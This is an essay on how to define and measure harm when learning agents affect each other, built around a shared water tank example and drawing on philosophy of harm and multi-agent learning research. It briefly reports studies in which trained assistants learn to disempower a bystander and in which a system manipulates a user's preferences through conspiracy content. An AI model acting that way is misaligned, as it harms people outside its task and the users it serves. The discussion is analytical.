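# What counts as harm when learning agents change each other's outcomes

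## What it means to ask whether one learning agent harmed another

A learning agent is a system that changes its behaviour in response to the results it gets. When several of them share a market, a road network or a water supply, each one's behaviour affects the conditions under which the others learn, and one agent's gain may come with another's loss. A regulator, a court, an engineer deciding what to train against, or the owner of the agent that lost may then have to judge whether agent A harmed agent C, or the people C acts for, while both were still learning. Philosophers and lawyers have argued for decades about what harm is, and machine learning researchers have more recently turned some of their answers into formulas. Much of that work considers one agent and one act. Harm is harder to judge when several agents adapt to each other, mainly because it is no longer clear what would have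 happened otherwise.

Agents already make deals in which the people they represent can lose out. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models bought and sold real belongings on behalf of 69 employees. Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once, and in two of them each participant had a fifty-fifty chance of getting a weaker model. A broken folding bike, with the same seller and buyer, went for $65 when the stronger model sold it and $38 when the weaker one did. On average the weaker model sold for less and paid more, yet participants rated its deals just as fair. Anthropic could tell what the weaker model cost people because it had another run to compare with. A real market runs only once, so anyone judging it has to work out what would have happened in the other run, including what each agent would have learned if the agents are learning ones.

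### Rewards, policies and moving surroundings

The standard framework for such agents is reinforcement learning. At each step an agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a number that scores the result. Its policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each situation. *An Efficient Approach for Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning Problems* (2025) gives the usual formal version, a map from states to probability distributions over actions. Learning means adjusting the policy so that total reward goes up. With several agents, each has its own stream of rewards, and the simplest measure of how agent $i$ fared over $T$ steps is the plain sum, as in *FairTest* (2026):

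$$x_i = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t^i$$

A lone learner can often treat its environment as fixed, but this stops working when a second learner is added. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) illustrates the problem with repeated rock-paper-scissors. One player leans towards paper, so the other learns to favour scissors. The first then meets scissors more often and shifts again, and neither faces the same opponent for long. This is called non-stationarity, and according to *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017), it means that most of the results for a single learner no longer hold.

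*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains that an agent's expected return can change solely because other agents updated their policies, even if its own policy and the objective environment stay the same. So a drop in C's rewards doesn't necessarily mean that C acted differently or that something in its physical surroundings broke. It also doesn't show that A harmed C, since any of the other learners may have caused the drop.

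### Harm, wrong, blame and liability

Whether A harmed C is a narrower question than whether A (or whoever runs A) did wrong, deserves blame or owes compensation. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg combined several of these questions. On his analysis, A harms B in the sense that concerns the law only if A's act was faulty, had no excuse or justification, violated B's right and had an adverse effect on B's interest. Perry (2003), in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, objects that most of these conditions do not belong in a definition of harm. Some legal systems impose strict liability (liability without fault), and a definition of harm that required fault would rule this out without argument. Fault or a violated right may well be necessary for blame or liability, but Perry holds that A has harmed B if A's act sets back B's interest, even without fault or a violated right.

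Ordinary usage supports Perry here. Feinberg himself allowed that an earthquake can do enormous harm in the everyday sense, even though nobody blames it. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, borrows a similar case from the philosopher Ben Bradley, in which a falling boulder harms the person underneath in the same way whether or not somebody pushed it.

The separation is especially useful for learning agents. Developers typically train them "myopically", as *AI Finds A Way* (2026) puts it, with no regard to how their actions will affect what the others learn. It would be a stretch to say that an agent trained this way intends anything towards C. If harm required intention or fault, most of what such agents do to each other would not count as harm, whatever losses it caused.

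Liability also leaves out a good deal of harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* notes that Anglo-American courts usually impose no liability for merely failing to prevent a harm, even one that would not have occurred but for the failure. Statutes limit liability further. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) on defective products applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. It covers software and includes a product's ability to keep learning among the factors in deciding whether it is defective. Claimants must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, though courts must presume some of this in hard cases. The directive covers death, injury, property damage and loss of data, but not damage to property used only for professional purposes. A commercial grower whose irrigation agent lost out to somebody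 else's agent would therefore probably have no claim under it for the crop, even if the harm were obvious. Other national law might still provide one.

### A shared water tank

Most of the disagreements about harm between learning agents show up in a small example. Agents A, B and C share a water tank for 100 rounds. C draws last in each round and gets a reward of 10 if the tank is full or 4 if another agent has drained it. A drained the tank every round, so C collected 400 in total. B stayed idle because A always emptied the tank before B could gain anything by draining it. Without A, B would have learned to drain the tank from round 21 on. C averaged 7 a round in the drier period before A arrived, when it found the tank full only half the time. C needs 5 a round to keep its crop alive.

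To say what C would have got without A, one needs a model that can answer questions of that kind. The usual tool is a structural causal model, a set of variables and equations that says how each variable depends on the others. Take a single round and leave B out for the moment. Let $D$ be 1 if A drains the tank and 0 if it does not, let $T$ be 1 if the tank is full when C draws and 0 otherwise, and let $R$ be C's reward:

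$$T = 1 - D$$

$$R = 4 + 6T$$

A's policy produced $D = 1$, which makes $T = 0$ and $R = 4$. To find what C would have got had A left the tank alone, we set $D$ to 0 regardless of A's policy and recompute the other variables, which gives $T = 1$ and $R = 10$. This is called an intervention, which Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, define as replacing a variable's equation with a fixed value while leaving every other equation unchanged. The equations run in one direction only, so forcing $R$ to 10 would not fill the tank. Intervening also differs from looking up rounds in which A happened to hold off, since A may have held off because of heavy rain, which would have filled the tank anyway.

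Now put B back. The tank is full only if neither agent drains it, so with $D_A$ and $D_B$ for the two of them the first equation becomes

$$T = (1 - D_A)(1 - D_B)$$

B's learning needs its own equation, in which $D_B = 1$ from round 21 on if A has left the tank alone so far, and $D_B = 0$ otherwise. Setting $D_A$ to 0 in every round now also changes $D_B$ to 1 from round 21 on. An analyst can allow that change or hold $D_B$ at 0, its actual value, as a second intervention. Both are valid operations on the same model, and the mathematics doesn't favour either.

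### When the loss had another cause waiting

On the counterfactual comparative account of harm, an event harms someone if and only if they would have been better off without it. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) bases a formal definition on this account, worked out for the simplest case, in which a single agent performs a single action. Under the closely related but-for test in law, an act caused a loss if the loss would not have occurred without the act.

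Not everyone accepts the counterfactual account of harm. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) presents causal definitions alongside the counterfactual ones. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) give an example in which the counterfactual definition ranks three tuberculosis treatments in a cycle, so that each ranks above one of the others and below the other.

Both the account and the but-for test have difficulty when something else would have caused the loss anyway. In pre-emption, one act causes a loss that a second, waiting cause would otherwise have produced. In the standard example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), two assassins aim at a dictator. One fires and kills him, and the other, seeing her pull the trigger, holds back. If the first had not fired, the second would have killed him.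 In overdetermination, two or more acts occur, each sufficient to cause the loss. Perry uses an American case decided in 1927, in which two fires with separate origins merged and burned down a house that either one alone would have destroyed.

Applied strictly, the but-for test clears both the assassin who fired and whoever started each fire. Courts mostly do not apply it that strictly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on legal causation, they hold the pre-empting party liable, as well as each culpable party whose act would have been enough alone to cause the harm. Theories of actual causation are attempts to explain why, by identifying what caused a particular event.

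From round 21 on, the water tank example is a case of pre-emption, because A did what B would otherwise have done. It would be a case of overdetermination if A and B had both opened the drain in the same round and either one alone would have emptied the tank.

### Four comparisons, four losses

C got 400. How much it lost depends on what one sets beside that figure.

| What the 400 is compared with | C's total in the comparison | C's loss |
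|---|---|---|
| A absent, B idle as it actually was | 100 × 10 = 1,000 | 600 |
| A absent, B learns to drain from round 21 | 20 × 10 + 80 × 4 = 520 | 120 |
| C's average before A arrived | 100 × 7 = 700 | 300 |
| What C needs to keep its crop alive | 100 × 5 = 500 | 100 |

Each of these comparisons is defensible. The counterfactual comparative account gives either 600 or 120, depending only on how we treat B. Current research uses both treatments, though to improve agents rather than to study harm. *Look Back* (2026) generates training data by changing one agent's action while keeping the other agents' actual actions fixed, as in the comparison that gives 600. *CoEvolve* (2026) takes a failed run, removes one agent at a branch point and reruns the rest of the process. This is closer to the comparison that gives 120, but it replays only one task, which is much less than B's whole course of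 learning.

Using the 300 as the baseline compares C with its own past. Unruh reports in *A Hybrid Account of Harm* that philosophers seldom take this comparison seriously because of apparently fatal counterexamples, but Perry defends a version of it. The 100 fits Beckers and colleagues' proposal to compare outcomes with a default utility, a level of well-being below which a caused outcome counts as harm. People may disagree about where that level lies, which Beckers and colleagues regard as a feature of their definition.

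The largest answer is six times the smallest, and better data would not close the gap. Every fact about the tank is already on the table, including what B would have learned, which in practice nobody would know for certain. What remains is a series of decisions, and they come up in roughly this order:

1. Whose losses count, and in what unit. C's reward may be a poor stand-in for what its owner cares about, and A and B have rewards of their own.
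2. What to compare the outcome with: a world without A's draining, C's past, or C's need. Writing that comparison down exactly brings further choices, such as whether good rounds may cancel out bad ones.
3. What the other agents would have done, if the comparison is with a world without A's draining. The entire difference between 600 and 120 lies here. Learning theorists face the same choice when they measure a learner's regret, with opponents' moves held fixed (external regret) or free to react (policy regret).
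4. What to make of the 80 rounds in which B would have drained the tank anyway. One can say that A cost C nothing in those rounds, or that A caused the loss and B's readiness to cause it is no excuse.
5. How to treat a loss that several agents cause together. The tank as described does not raise this problem, but it would as soon as B began to drain alongside A.

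## Whose losses count and how to measure them

So far we have measured C's losses at the tank in units of reward, a number that an engineer picks so that training produces the behaviour they want. Reward may not track how well anyone is doing, whether that is the artificial agent, the person it works for, or a bystander who has no agent at the tank.

### Reward and welfare

Suppose C's engineer had scored a full tank as 1 and a drained one as 0, instead of 10 and 4. C would have the same reasons to act, but its loss with A absent and B idle would be 100 instead of 600. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) gives the general rule that two utility functions represent the same preferences exactly when multiplying one by a positive number and adding a constant yields the other. The ratio between C's losses stays the same under such a change, so C still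 loses five times as much if B stays idle as it does if B learns to drain (100 against 20 on the new scale). But the size of a loss means little by itself, and comparing C's loss of 600 with a gain of 600 for A requires a further argument that the two units are worth the same.

The zero point of a reward scale is just as arbitrary. *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014) treats a "negative reward" as only a number below zero, and suggests that an experience is more plausibly negative if the agent tries to get out of it and do less of it in future.

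This assumes that the agent has experiences. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, call it uncertain and contested whether AI models have welfare of their own. If they do, what harms them depends on what welfare is. On experientialist theories, it consists of good and bad experiences, and on desire theories, it consists of getting what one wants. Earlier work on AI welfare also lists modification among the things that would, on the face of it, harm such a system, so retraining C might itself be a harm. An irrigation controller seems much less likely to have welfare than a large language model. For simple agents, it seems reasonable to count a drop in reward as harm only where the reward reflects someone's interests.

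Those interests usually belong to the person the agent serves, and the agent's reward may not reflect them. In an example by Sourbut and colleagues, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway and a beachfront road. A car that has the road to itself gets a reward of 6 on the motorway or 2 on the beachfront. If both cars take the same road, each gets 3 on the motorway or 0 on the beachfront. When the second car joins the first on the motorway, the first car's reward falls from 6 to 3. But its passenger may have preferred the beachfront road. Part of her bad journey is then due to her own car's choice of road, and it would be a mistake to attribute that part to the other car.

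Bystanders have no reward stream to consult. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to help one simulated user in a small grid world while a second simulated person tried to move around the same space. In one layout, the bystander started out trapped in a corner behind a box. The assistant learned to leave the box there because moving it never helped the user.

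### Return, options and a supplied utility function

One way to measure what others lose is by their expected future return. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, add such a term to an agent's own reward during training. Let $s'$ be the state in which the agent leaves the world, and let $V$ be a value function, which gives the return that somebody can expect from each state. Since the agent may not know what is good for others, it averages over several candidates:

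$$F(s') = \sum_V P(V)\,V(s')$$

Suppose A assigns a probability of 0.8 to C's grower depending on the tank, in which case a full tank is worth 10 to her and a drained one 4. With probability 0.2 she has her own well and gets 10 either way. Leaving the tank drained then scores $0.8 \times 4 + 0.2 \times 10 = 5.2$, against 10 for leaving it full. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also consider using only the worst case, which gives the drained tank a score of 4. A third version replaces $V(s')$ with the lower of $V(s')$ and the value of the initial state, so the agent loses by making things worse but gains nothing by making them better. This version is the closest to a measure of harm, because the other two also reward A for helping.

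All three versions assume that the other agents have fixed policies and act only after the first agent has finished. But at the tank, the value of a state to C depends on what B learns later.

A second approach counts what others can still do. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues give each skill or task a set $I$ of states from which somebody could start it, and score the final state by

$$\sum_I P(I)\,\mathbf{1}[s' \in I]$$

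where the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the task can start from $s'$ and 0 if it can't. Yang and colleagues use a finer measure called empowerment, the mutual information between a person's next few actions and the state they lead to. If every action leads to the same place, empowerment is zero. The bystander's loss is the drop in empowerment, added up over an episode, compared with an assistant that acts at random. By this measure the trained assistants disempowered the bystander in between 27% and 96% of layouts, depending on what they could do and what they aimed at. The 96% came from assistants that inferred the user's goal and could freeze the bystander for three steps. With the same powers but the aim of maximising the user's empowerment, the figure was 27%.

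Empowerment can reveal a loss that return does not, as when somebody else now waters C's field and C's own actions no longer make any difference. It also counts the loss of options nobody wanted. If C's grower would never draw water at night, a tank that is empty only at night reduces her options without harming her crops.

The third approach, used in *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022), is to have the modeller write down a utility function over outcomes. It suits the tank best, because the modeller can include what the grower cares about, including that the crop dies below a certain point. But the figure for harm is only as reliable as the modeller's judgement.

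### When the affected party comes to want something else

Suppose C's grower switches after 50 dry rounds from tomatoes to a crop that does as well on a drained tank as on a full one. With B idle, her loss is 600 if we use her original standards throughout. It is 300 if we judge each round by what she wanted at the time, and zero if we judge all 100 rounds by what she wants at the end.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show how far such answers can diverge. An AI system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories, which he initially doesn't want. The first exposure scores $-100$ by his preferences at the time, but it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one at $+100$. Taking doing nothing as 0, the total over $H$ steps is

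$$-100 + 100(H - 1)$$

This is negative for one step, zero for two and positive from the third onwards. By Bob's original preferences, every further exposure makes things worse. Whether the system harmed Bob therefore depends on whether we use his original or his changed preferences, and on how many steps we count.

Carroll and colleagues find that judging a system by a person's original preferences also fails. They adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he is unhappy. Another option is to use the preferences a person would have developed without the system, but this gives up on the system ever helping someone develop better ones. A stricter test accepts a policy only if it is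 at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could come to have. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes this test. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is impractically cautious.

Asking the grower doesn't settle the matter either. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that people partly form their preferences as they state them, and that they state different ones depending on whether they must choose, rate or price the options. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) offers a partly helpful distinction between satisfying a preference that a system has induced and the flourishing that comes with an informed, reflectively endorsed and revisable commitment. The grower's new standards have a fair claim to count if she changed crops after looking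 into it and could change back, but a much weaker claim if A left her no choice. Drawing this distinction requires a view about what makes a life go well.

### When to stop counting

The length of the period over which losses are counted can reverse a verdict about harm even if nobody's preferences change, because agents learn from their losses. In a variant of the example, A drains the tank for 20 rounds and then leaves permanently, with B idle throughout. During those 20 rounds C learns to use water sparingly, and from round 21 on it gets 12 a round instead of 10. Compared with where it would have been without A, C is down 120 after 20 rounds and down 60 after 50, breaks even after 80, and is 40 ahead after 100.

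Discounting, which is standard in reinforcement learning, has a similar effect and is easier to overlook. If each round counts 1% less than the one before, C's gain of 40 over the 100 rounds becomes a loss of about 19. An engineer may have set the discount factor for reasons unrelated to harm.

Short periods can mislead in the other direction. In Carroll and colleagues' example, clickbait raises a user's reward at first, then lowers it as the user loses trust in the recommendations. There is probably no general rule for choosing the period, but evaluators should fix it before looking at the totals and say so if another reasonable choice would change the answer.

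### Is the comparative account neutral about well-being?

One attraction of the counterfactual comparative account is that it seems compatible with any theory of well-being, because its definition of harm leaves "better off" unspecified.

De Villiers-Botha (2018), in a reply to Hanna that is also titled *Harm*, argues that this neutrality is illusory. The argument rests on two standing problems for the account, pre-emption and omission. The omission problem is that the account seems to count merely failing to benefit someone as harm. If a man decides not to give his neighbour a present, the neighbour is worse off than if he had given it, yet few people would say he harmed the neighbour. According to De Villiers-Botha, both problems arise because we implicitly draw on ideas about well-being when we judge such cases, and the account has no room for those ideas.

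A defender could reply that an account is neutral in the sense that matters if it works with any theory of well-being. On this view, the grower who changed crops has one loss on a desire theory and perhaps another on an experientialist one, and the account is correct to allow both. This protects the definition, but anyone who has to reach a verdict must still choose a theory of well-being before the account gives an answer. De Villiers-Botha also makes a stronger claim, that if our intuitions about omissions already rest on a view of well-being, a definition without one can't match them, whichever theory is added later.

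### Adding up harms

Beckers and colleagues fill in the blank with a utility function $u$ and their default utility, written $d$. If an act causes outcome $o$ where an alternative would have led to $o'$, the amount of harm is

$$\max\bigl(0,\ \min(d,\,u(o')) - u(o)\bigr)$$

If there are several alternatives, the harm is the largest result. The harm is zero if the act did not cause the outcome, by the test in their earlier qualitative definition. The $\min$ ensures that nobody counts as harmed for missing out on more than the default, or on more than was possible. In their example, Alice owes a customary tip of $20 but has only $5 on her. She doesn't harm the waiter if she gives all $5, but if she gives $1, the harm is the missing $4.

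If we set C's default at the 500 it needs, the harm is $500 - 400 = 100$ regardless of what B would have done. Without A, C would have got 1,000 or 520, depending on B, and both are above 500. If the default were above 520, the harm would depend on what B would have done.

When the outcome is uncertain, one can multiply each possible harm by its probability. The default can change which act is best. Beckers and colleagues compare a medicine that keeps a patient stable (utility 0.5) with surgery that gives full health (utility 1) but kills with a small probability $p$. If the default is full health, the medicine causes a harm of 0.5 and the surgery causes an expected harm of $p$. If the patient has got used to the medicine and the default is 0.5, the medicine causes no harm and the surgery causes an expected harm of $0.5p$.

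Adding up over people brings a different difficulty. Suppose one policy is certain to harm a particular person by 1 unit, and another gives each of $n$ people a $1/n$ chance of the same harm. The expected harms sum to 1 in both cases, yet most of us feel very differently about the two. Beckers and colleagues, who take the case from Heidari and colleagues, conclude that the plain sum leaves something out. Decision theory offers several other rules. One can judge a policy by its worst outcome, or by the most it could turn out to fall short of the best alternative. The rule they develop furthest is probability weighting, which passes each probability through a function $w$ before summing:

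$$w(p_1) + \dots + w(p_n)$$

Whether this rescues the intuition depends on $w$. If $w$ maps a one-in-a-thousand chance to 0, the spread-out risk scores 0 and the certain victim scores 1, as intended. If $w$ maps that chance to 0.005, the risk spread over a thousand people scores 5, and singling out a victim looks like the better policy. Beckers and colleagues note that people do both: they ignore the risk of a fatal crash on an ordinary drive and exaggerate the risk of a terrorist attack. After September 11, 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and more people died as a result. Weighting may describe how people react to risk, but those deaths are a good reason for regulators not to weight risks the same way.

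Their other proposal penalises unfairness directly. The modeller lists in advance the groups that a policy should not single out, and adds a penalty $\alpha$ to the summed harm if the average harm in any listed group exceeds the overall average by more than $\beta$. A group can be one person, or one agent's owner. If $\alpha$ is large enough, any policy that singles out no listed group has a lower total than every policy that does.

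### Welfare floors and cost caps

The tank shows why a sum alone isn't enough. Suppose that these are welfare figures per round and that B stays idle:

| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A never drains | 3 | 2 | 10 | 15 |
| A always drains | 12 | 2 | 4 | 18 |

Over 100 rounds, draining raises total welfare by 300 while C loses 600. Whether the total rises depends on the scale used for A's welfare. If that scale is halved, which doesn't change A's behaviour, draining lowers the total from 13.5 to 12 a round. C's loss is the same on both scales.

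Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, propose constraints for a single AI model whose choices affect many people. The first is a welfare floor. The designer maximises weighted total welfare on condition that each party $n$ gets at least $b_n$:

$$\max \sum_n w_n U_n \quad \text{subject to} \quad U_n \ge b_n \ \text{for every } n$$

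If everyone has equal weight and C's floor is an average of 5 a round, A may drain in 83 of the 100 rounds, which leaves C with 502. The total gain falls from 300 to 249. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a floor is equivalent to giving extra weight to whoever would otherwise fall below it. Here C's weight must be 1.5 times A's.

They also propose a cap on the cost that accommodating one party may impose on the rest. Write $\bar U_{-n}$ for the weighted average welfare of everyone except $n$, and $\bar U_{-n}^0$ for its value at some reference point. The condition is

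$$\bar U_{-n} \ge \bar U_{-n}^0 - b_n$$

In the reference case, where A never drains the tank, B and C average 6 a round, and draining lowers that by 3 in each round it happens. With a tolerance of 1, A may drain in 33 rounds. But the cap applies only to the average. If every drained round also brought B an extra 6, the average would not fall, and A could drain every round while C got 4. The floor is better for protecting one particular party, but it applies regardless of who caused the shortfall, so it would restrict A just as much if a drought had left C short of water.

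A third condition allows a party to lose out if the public gain is large enough. With $U$ for weighted total welfare, a superscript 0 for the reference point, and $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 for how public-spirited people are, it requires

$$(1-\gamma)(U_n^0 - U_n) \le \gamma\,(U - U^0)$$

With equal weights of one third, C loses 6 a round from draining, while $U$ rises by 1. For the two to balance, C would have to put six times as much weight on the public gain as on its own loss. That means a $\gamma$ of about 0.86, which is high for a grower whose crop is dying.

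Wojtowicz and colleagues tested welfare floors on the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared AI responses. Maximising total welfare without a floor left some of them worse off than if the model had chosen at random. Floors prevented this but lowered average welfare, because of a small number of people whose floors were binding. Everyone else would have done better if those few had not taken part, so by that comparison the protected people made the others worse off.

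A floor and a cap can therefore conflict. Suppose A has drained the tank for years, and the regulator takes this as the reference point. Every round in which A holds off for C's sake then counts as a loss to A. With a tolerance of 0.5 for C, the cap requires A to drain in at least 89 rounds out of 100, but C's floor allows at most 83, so the regulator can't satisfy both. The conflict would not arise if the reference point were a full tank.

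## Choosing what to compare the outcome with

A regulator who takes years of draining as the reference point reaches different verdicts from one who takes a full tank. Much of the philosophical literature on harm is about this kind of choice. Philosophers broadly agree that to harm C is to affect C's well-being for the worse, but they disagree about what "worse" should be measured against. In the tank example, C's total of 400 is a loss of 600, 120, 300 or 100, depending on the comparison.

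### Worse off than without the event

The most popular answer is the counterfactual comparative account, which compares how C fared with how it would have fared if A had not drained the tank. Feinberg made this comparison part of his analysis of harm. In one of his examples, somebody detains a contestant so that she misses the Miss America pageant, which she would have won, along with a million dollars. Feinberg holds that she is no worse off than before, but that her captor has harmed her.

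Pitcovski's *Explaining Harm* (2022) gives a version that also measures harm, similar to one Ben Bradley published in 2009. In this version, an event harms someone to the degree that the actual world is worse for them than the nearest possible world in which the event does not occur. The nearest world is, roughly, the one that departs least from what really happened.

This account handles cases in which an event is bad only because it ends something good. If people cease to exist when they die, someone who dies painlessly at twenty is never in a bad state, but they lose decades of a good life. The account also separates an act's effects from the effects of everything else happening at the time. In *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, Immerman imagines a patient whose doctor slows a steadily worsening illness. The patient ends up worse off than before the treatment, but the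 treatment helped. Medical researchers avoid confusing the effects of an illness with those of its treatment by comparing treated patients with untreated ones, and the counterfactual account applies the same idea to a single patient.

Klocksiem (2012), in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm*, replies to the omission and pre-emption problems and three other objections, and accepts that the comparison depends on context, as counterfactuals usually do. Neil Feit, another defender, is willing to give harm a more limited role in ethics if the account fits badly with the moral weight people attach to harm. *Feit on the normative importance of harm* (2023) argues that this defence fails.

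A difficulty that matters more for learning agents is that "had A not drained the tank" doesn't specify what A would have done instead. On the usual reading, we compare the outcome with what would have happened if A had done whatever else it was most likely to do. The philosopher Alastair Norcross tests this reading with an example in which the basketball coach Bobby Knight loses his temper and chokes somebody. Knight has been taking anger-management classes, and if he had not choked his victim, he would have done something much worse. On the usual reading, then, the choking benefits the victim. Eggleston (2025), in *Some Acts Really Harm*, defends the counterfactual account against Norcross but gives up this reading because it makes the verdict depend too much on the agent's character.

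Johansson and Risberg describe a related problem in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, and it also applies to the tank. Suppose A can use the tank in four ways, which leave C with 10, 9, 2 or 1 a round. Leaving C with 9 is a harm if A would otherwise have left C with 10, and leaving C with 2 is not a harm if A would otherwise have left C with 1. If both are true, anyone who wanted A to avoid harming C would have a reason to prefer that C got 2 instead of 9.

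A learning agent's next most likely action also changes as the agent updates its policy. In round 10, A's alternative to draining the tank might be to stay idle. By round 90, it might be to drain the tank and block the inflow. Draining alone would then harm C in round 10 and benefit C in round 90, although C gets 4 both times.

Learning also makes it unclear how much of the past the comparison should change. Suppose B is idle and we want to know how much C lost because of A's draining in round 40 alone. If we change only that round, the answer is 6. But A drained in round 40 because of what it had learned in earlier rounds, so the nearest world in which it doesn't drain then may be one in which it never learned to drain. In that world, C is 240 better off by the end of round 40. Pitcovski objects that this kind of reasoning, known as backtracking, adds the harm of earlier events to the harm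 of the later one. An intervention in a structural causal model avoids the problem by leaving the earlier rounds unchanged.

Pitcovski argues that holding the past fixed can also give the wrong answer. In one example, an army threatens a town with a lifetime of torture unless the townspeople hand over a corpse by midnight. They hold a lottery, Joseph loses, and the others give him a painful poison that kills him. If we keep the poisoning and remove only the death, the army tortures everyone, including Joseph, so his death looks like a benefit to him. Pitcovski finds this implausible. I find it easier to accept, given how bad Joseph's prospects were by then. For learning agents, the alternative also seems worse, because it would attribute the effects of the agent's whole training history to every action.

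### Fixing what the agent does instead

One repair is to choose the alternative outcome in advance. When a negligent doctor improves a patient's condition by less than she should have, Feinberg compares the outcome with what would have happened if she had done what she ought to. Immerman objects that people sometimes have a duty to harm. A parent who throws a rock at a dog to stop it attacking a toddler does what a parent should, and still harms the dog. A more basic obstacle in the tank example is that perhaps nobody has decided how much water A is entitled to.

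Immerman proposes that A harms C if it leaves C worse off than if A had done nothing to C. This test doesn't depend on the agent's temper or require a view about its duties. *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm* raises a problem about agents who do several things at once. In its example, Alexander kicks Brian very hard while treating him to a nice song. If Alexander had done nothing to Brian, there would have been neither kick nor song, and Brian would have been better off, so the song counts as a harm. Software agents often take several actions at once. If A mends a leak each time it drains the tank, mending the leak counts as a harm to C unless the analyst specifies which of A's actions to remove.

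Being idle also differs from being absent. Suppose B keeps away from any tank where it can detect A. If A had been present but idle, B would have stayed away and C would have got 1,000. If A had been absent, B would have learned to drain from round 21 and C would have got 520. C therefore lost 600 if we compare the outcome with A being idle, but 120 if we compare it with A being absent.

Norcross thinks neither of these readings works. In his main example, a scientist is about to inflict agony on a victim and hands the controls to a passer-by. If she presses nothing, the victim suffers the maximum pain. Button 99 reduces the pain very slightly, button 98 a little more, and so on down to button 0, which prevents it altogether. She presses 99. On both readings she has benefited the victim, who would have suffered more if she had been idle or absent. Norcross finds this incredible because she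 could have pressed 0.

Eggleston accepts that pressing 99 was a monstrous choice and also, strictly speaking, a tiny benefit. To support this, he reverses the case, so that the victim is about to enjoy extreme pleasure and button 99 takes a little of it away. Most of us would call that a small harm, even though the other buttons would have taken away more. I think Eggleston is right that we can condemn the original choice without calling it a harm, but his defence works only if we know what would have happened had the agent done nothing or been absent.

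### Stating the alternative openly

On Norcross's contextualist account, an act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than the "appropriate alternative" would have, and which alternative is appropriate depends largely on which one the speakers have in mind. He imagines that his father writes a will leaving him half the estate. Without a will he would have inherited everything, but he has been a bad son and deserves nothing. It may be true to say that the will harmed him when people are discussing his plans for investing the whole estate, and true to say that it benefited him when they are discussing how he treated his father.

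Eggleston objects that somebody could then truly call an act a harm on Monday and truly deny it on Tuesday, without learning anything new about the act. Competent speakers know that what "I" and "here" refer to depends on who is speaking and where, but hardly anyone thinks that "harm" works this way. Norcross, in *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance*, replies that Eggleston's account needs an appropriate alternative too, since a speaker has to know whether to imagine the agent idle or absent. Eggleston defends both readings without choosing between them. This leaves open whether C lost 600 or 120 when B avoids A, so Norcross's reply has some force for learning agents even if Eggleston is right about the English word.

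In a dispute over the tank, C's grower will naturally compare the outcome with a full tank, and A's operator will compare it with what B would have done. On Norcross's view, both of their claims may be true. But a training objective or a regulation has no conversational context to make one alternative salient, so whoever writes it has to choose one. They should do so openly, because the choice largely determines what counts as harm.

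Contrastive accounts build the choice into the definition. Northcott (2015), in *Harm and Causation*, writes $c$ for the actual event and $e$ for its actual effect, and $c^*$ and $e^*$ for the alternatives with which we contrast them. Someone suffers harm when both of these hold:

1. $c$ rather than $c^*$ causes $e$ rather than $e^*$.
2. $e$ leaves them worse off than $e^*$ would have.

Northcott reads the first condition counterfactually, as meaning that $c^*$ would have led to $e^*$. Thomas Bontly has also defended a contrastive account. Suppose B stays idle and A drains in every round. C ends up 150 worse off than if A had drained in only three rounds out of four, but 400 better off than if A had also wrecked C's pump, which would have left C with nothing. Both statements are true, and once we have named the contrast, whether C suffered harm is as objective as the counterfactual behind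 it.

Northcott also uses contrasts to deal with timing. The hero of *The Six Million Dollar Man* shatters his legs in an accident and later gets better, bionic ones. The accident harms him if we consider his well-being just afterwards, but benefits him if we consider it over the long run. C is in a similar position when an early loss leads it to learn a better strategy.

A contrastive account gives silly answers when the contrast is badly chosen. In one of Johansson and Risberg's examples, Batman gives Robin a set containing one very good golf club instead of giving him nothing. He could also have given him an excellent set of two. His gift causes Robin to own an odd number of clubs rather than an even number. If the nearest way for Robin to own an even number is to get the excellent set, the gift counts as harming him. Johansson and Risberg add that contrastive accounts have trouble explaining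 why harm matters morally. Carlson (2018) tentatively concludes that a contrastive version of the counterfactual account is not much help either. Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *From Contextualism to Contrastivism in Moral Theory*, still recommends moving from Norcross's view to a contrastive one, because it is so hard to specify the context and the appropriate alternative. That seems a good reason for an engineer, because other people can see a stated contrast and object if it is a poor one.

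### Worse off than before

Comparing the outcome with C's own past requires no imagined alternative. Immerman rejects this approach but considers this perhaps its biggest attraction, since counterfactual theories have run into so many problems elsewhere in philosophy. Perry holds that a person is harmed only if one of their interests has actually got worse over time, though he does not think every such worsening is a harm. He imagines a fire that burns down a house just when a second fire would have reached it if the first had not used up the fuel in between. The owner is never worse off than he would have been without the first fire, but it seems absurd to deny that the first fire harmed him.

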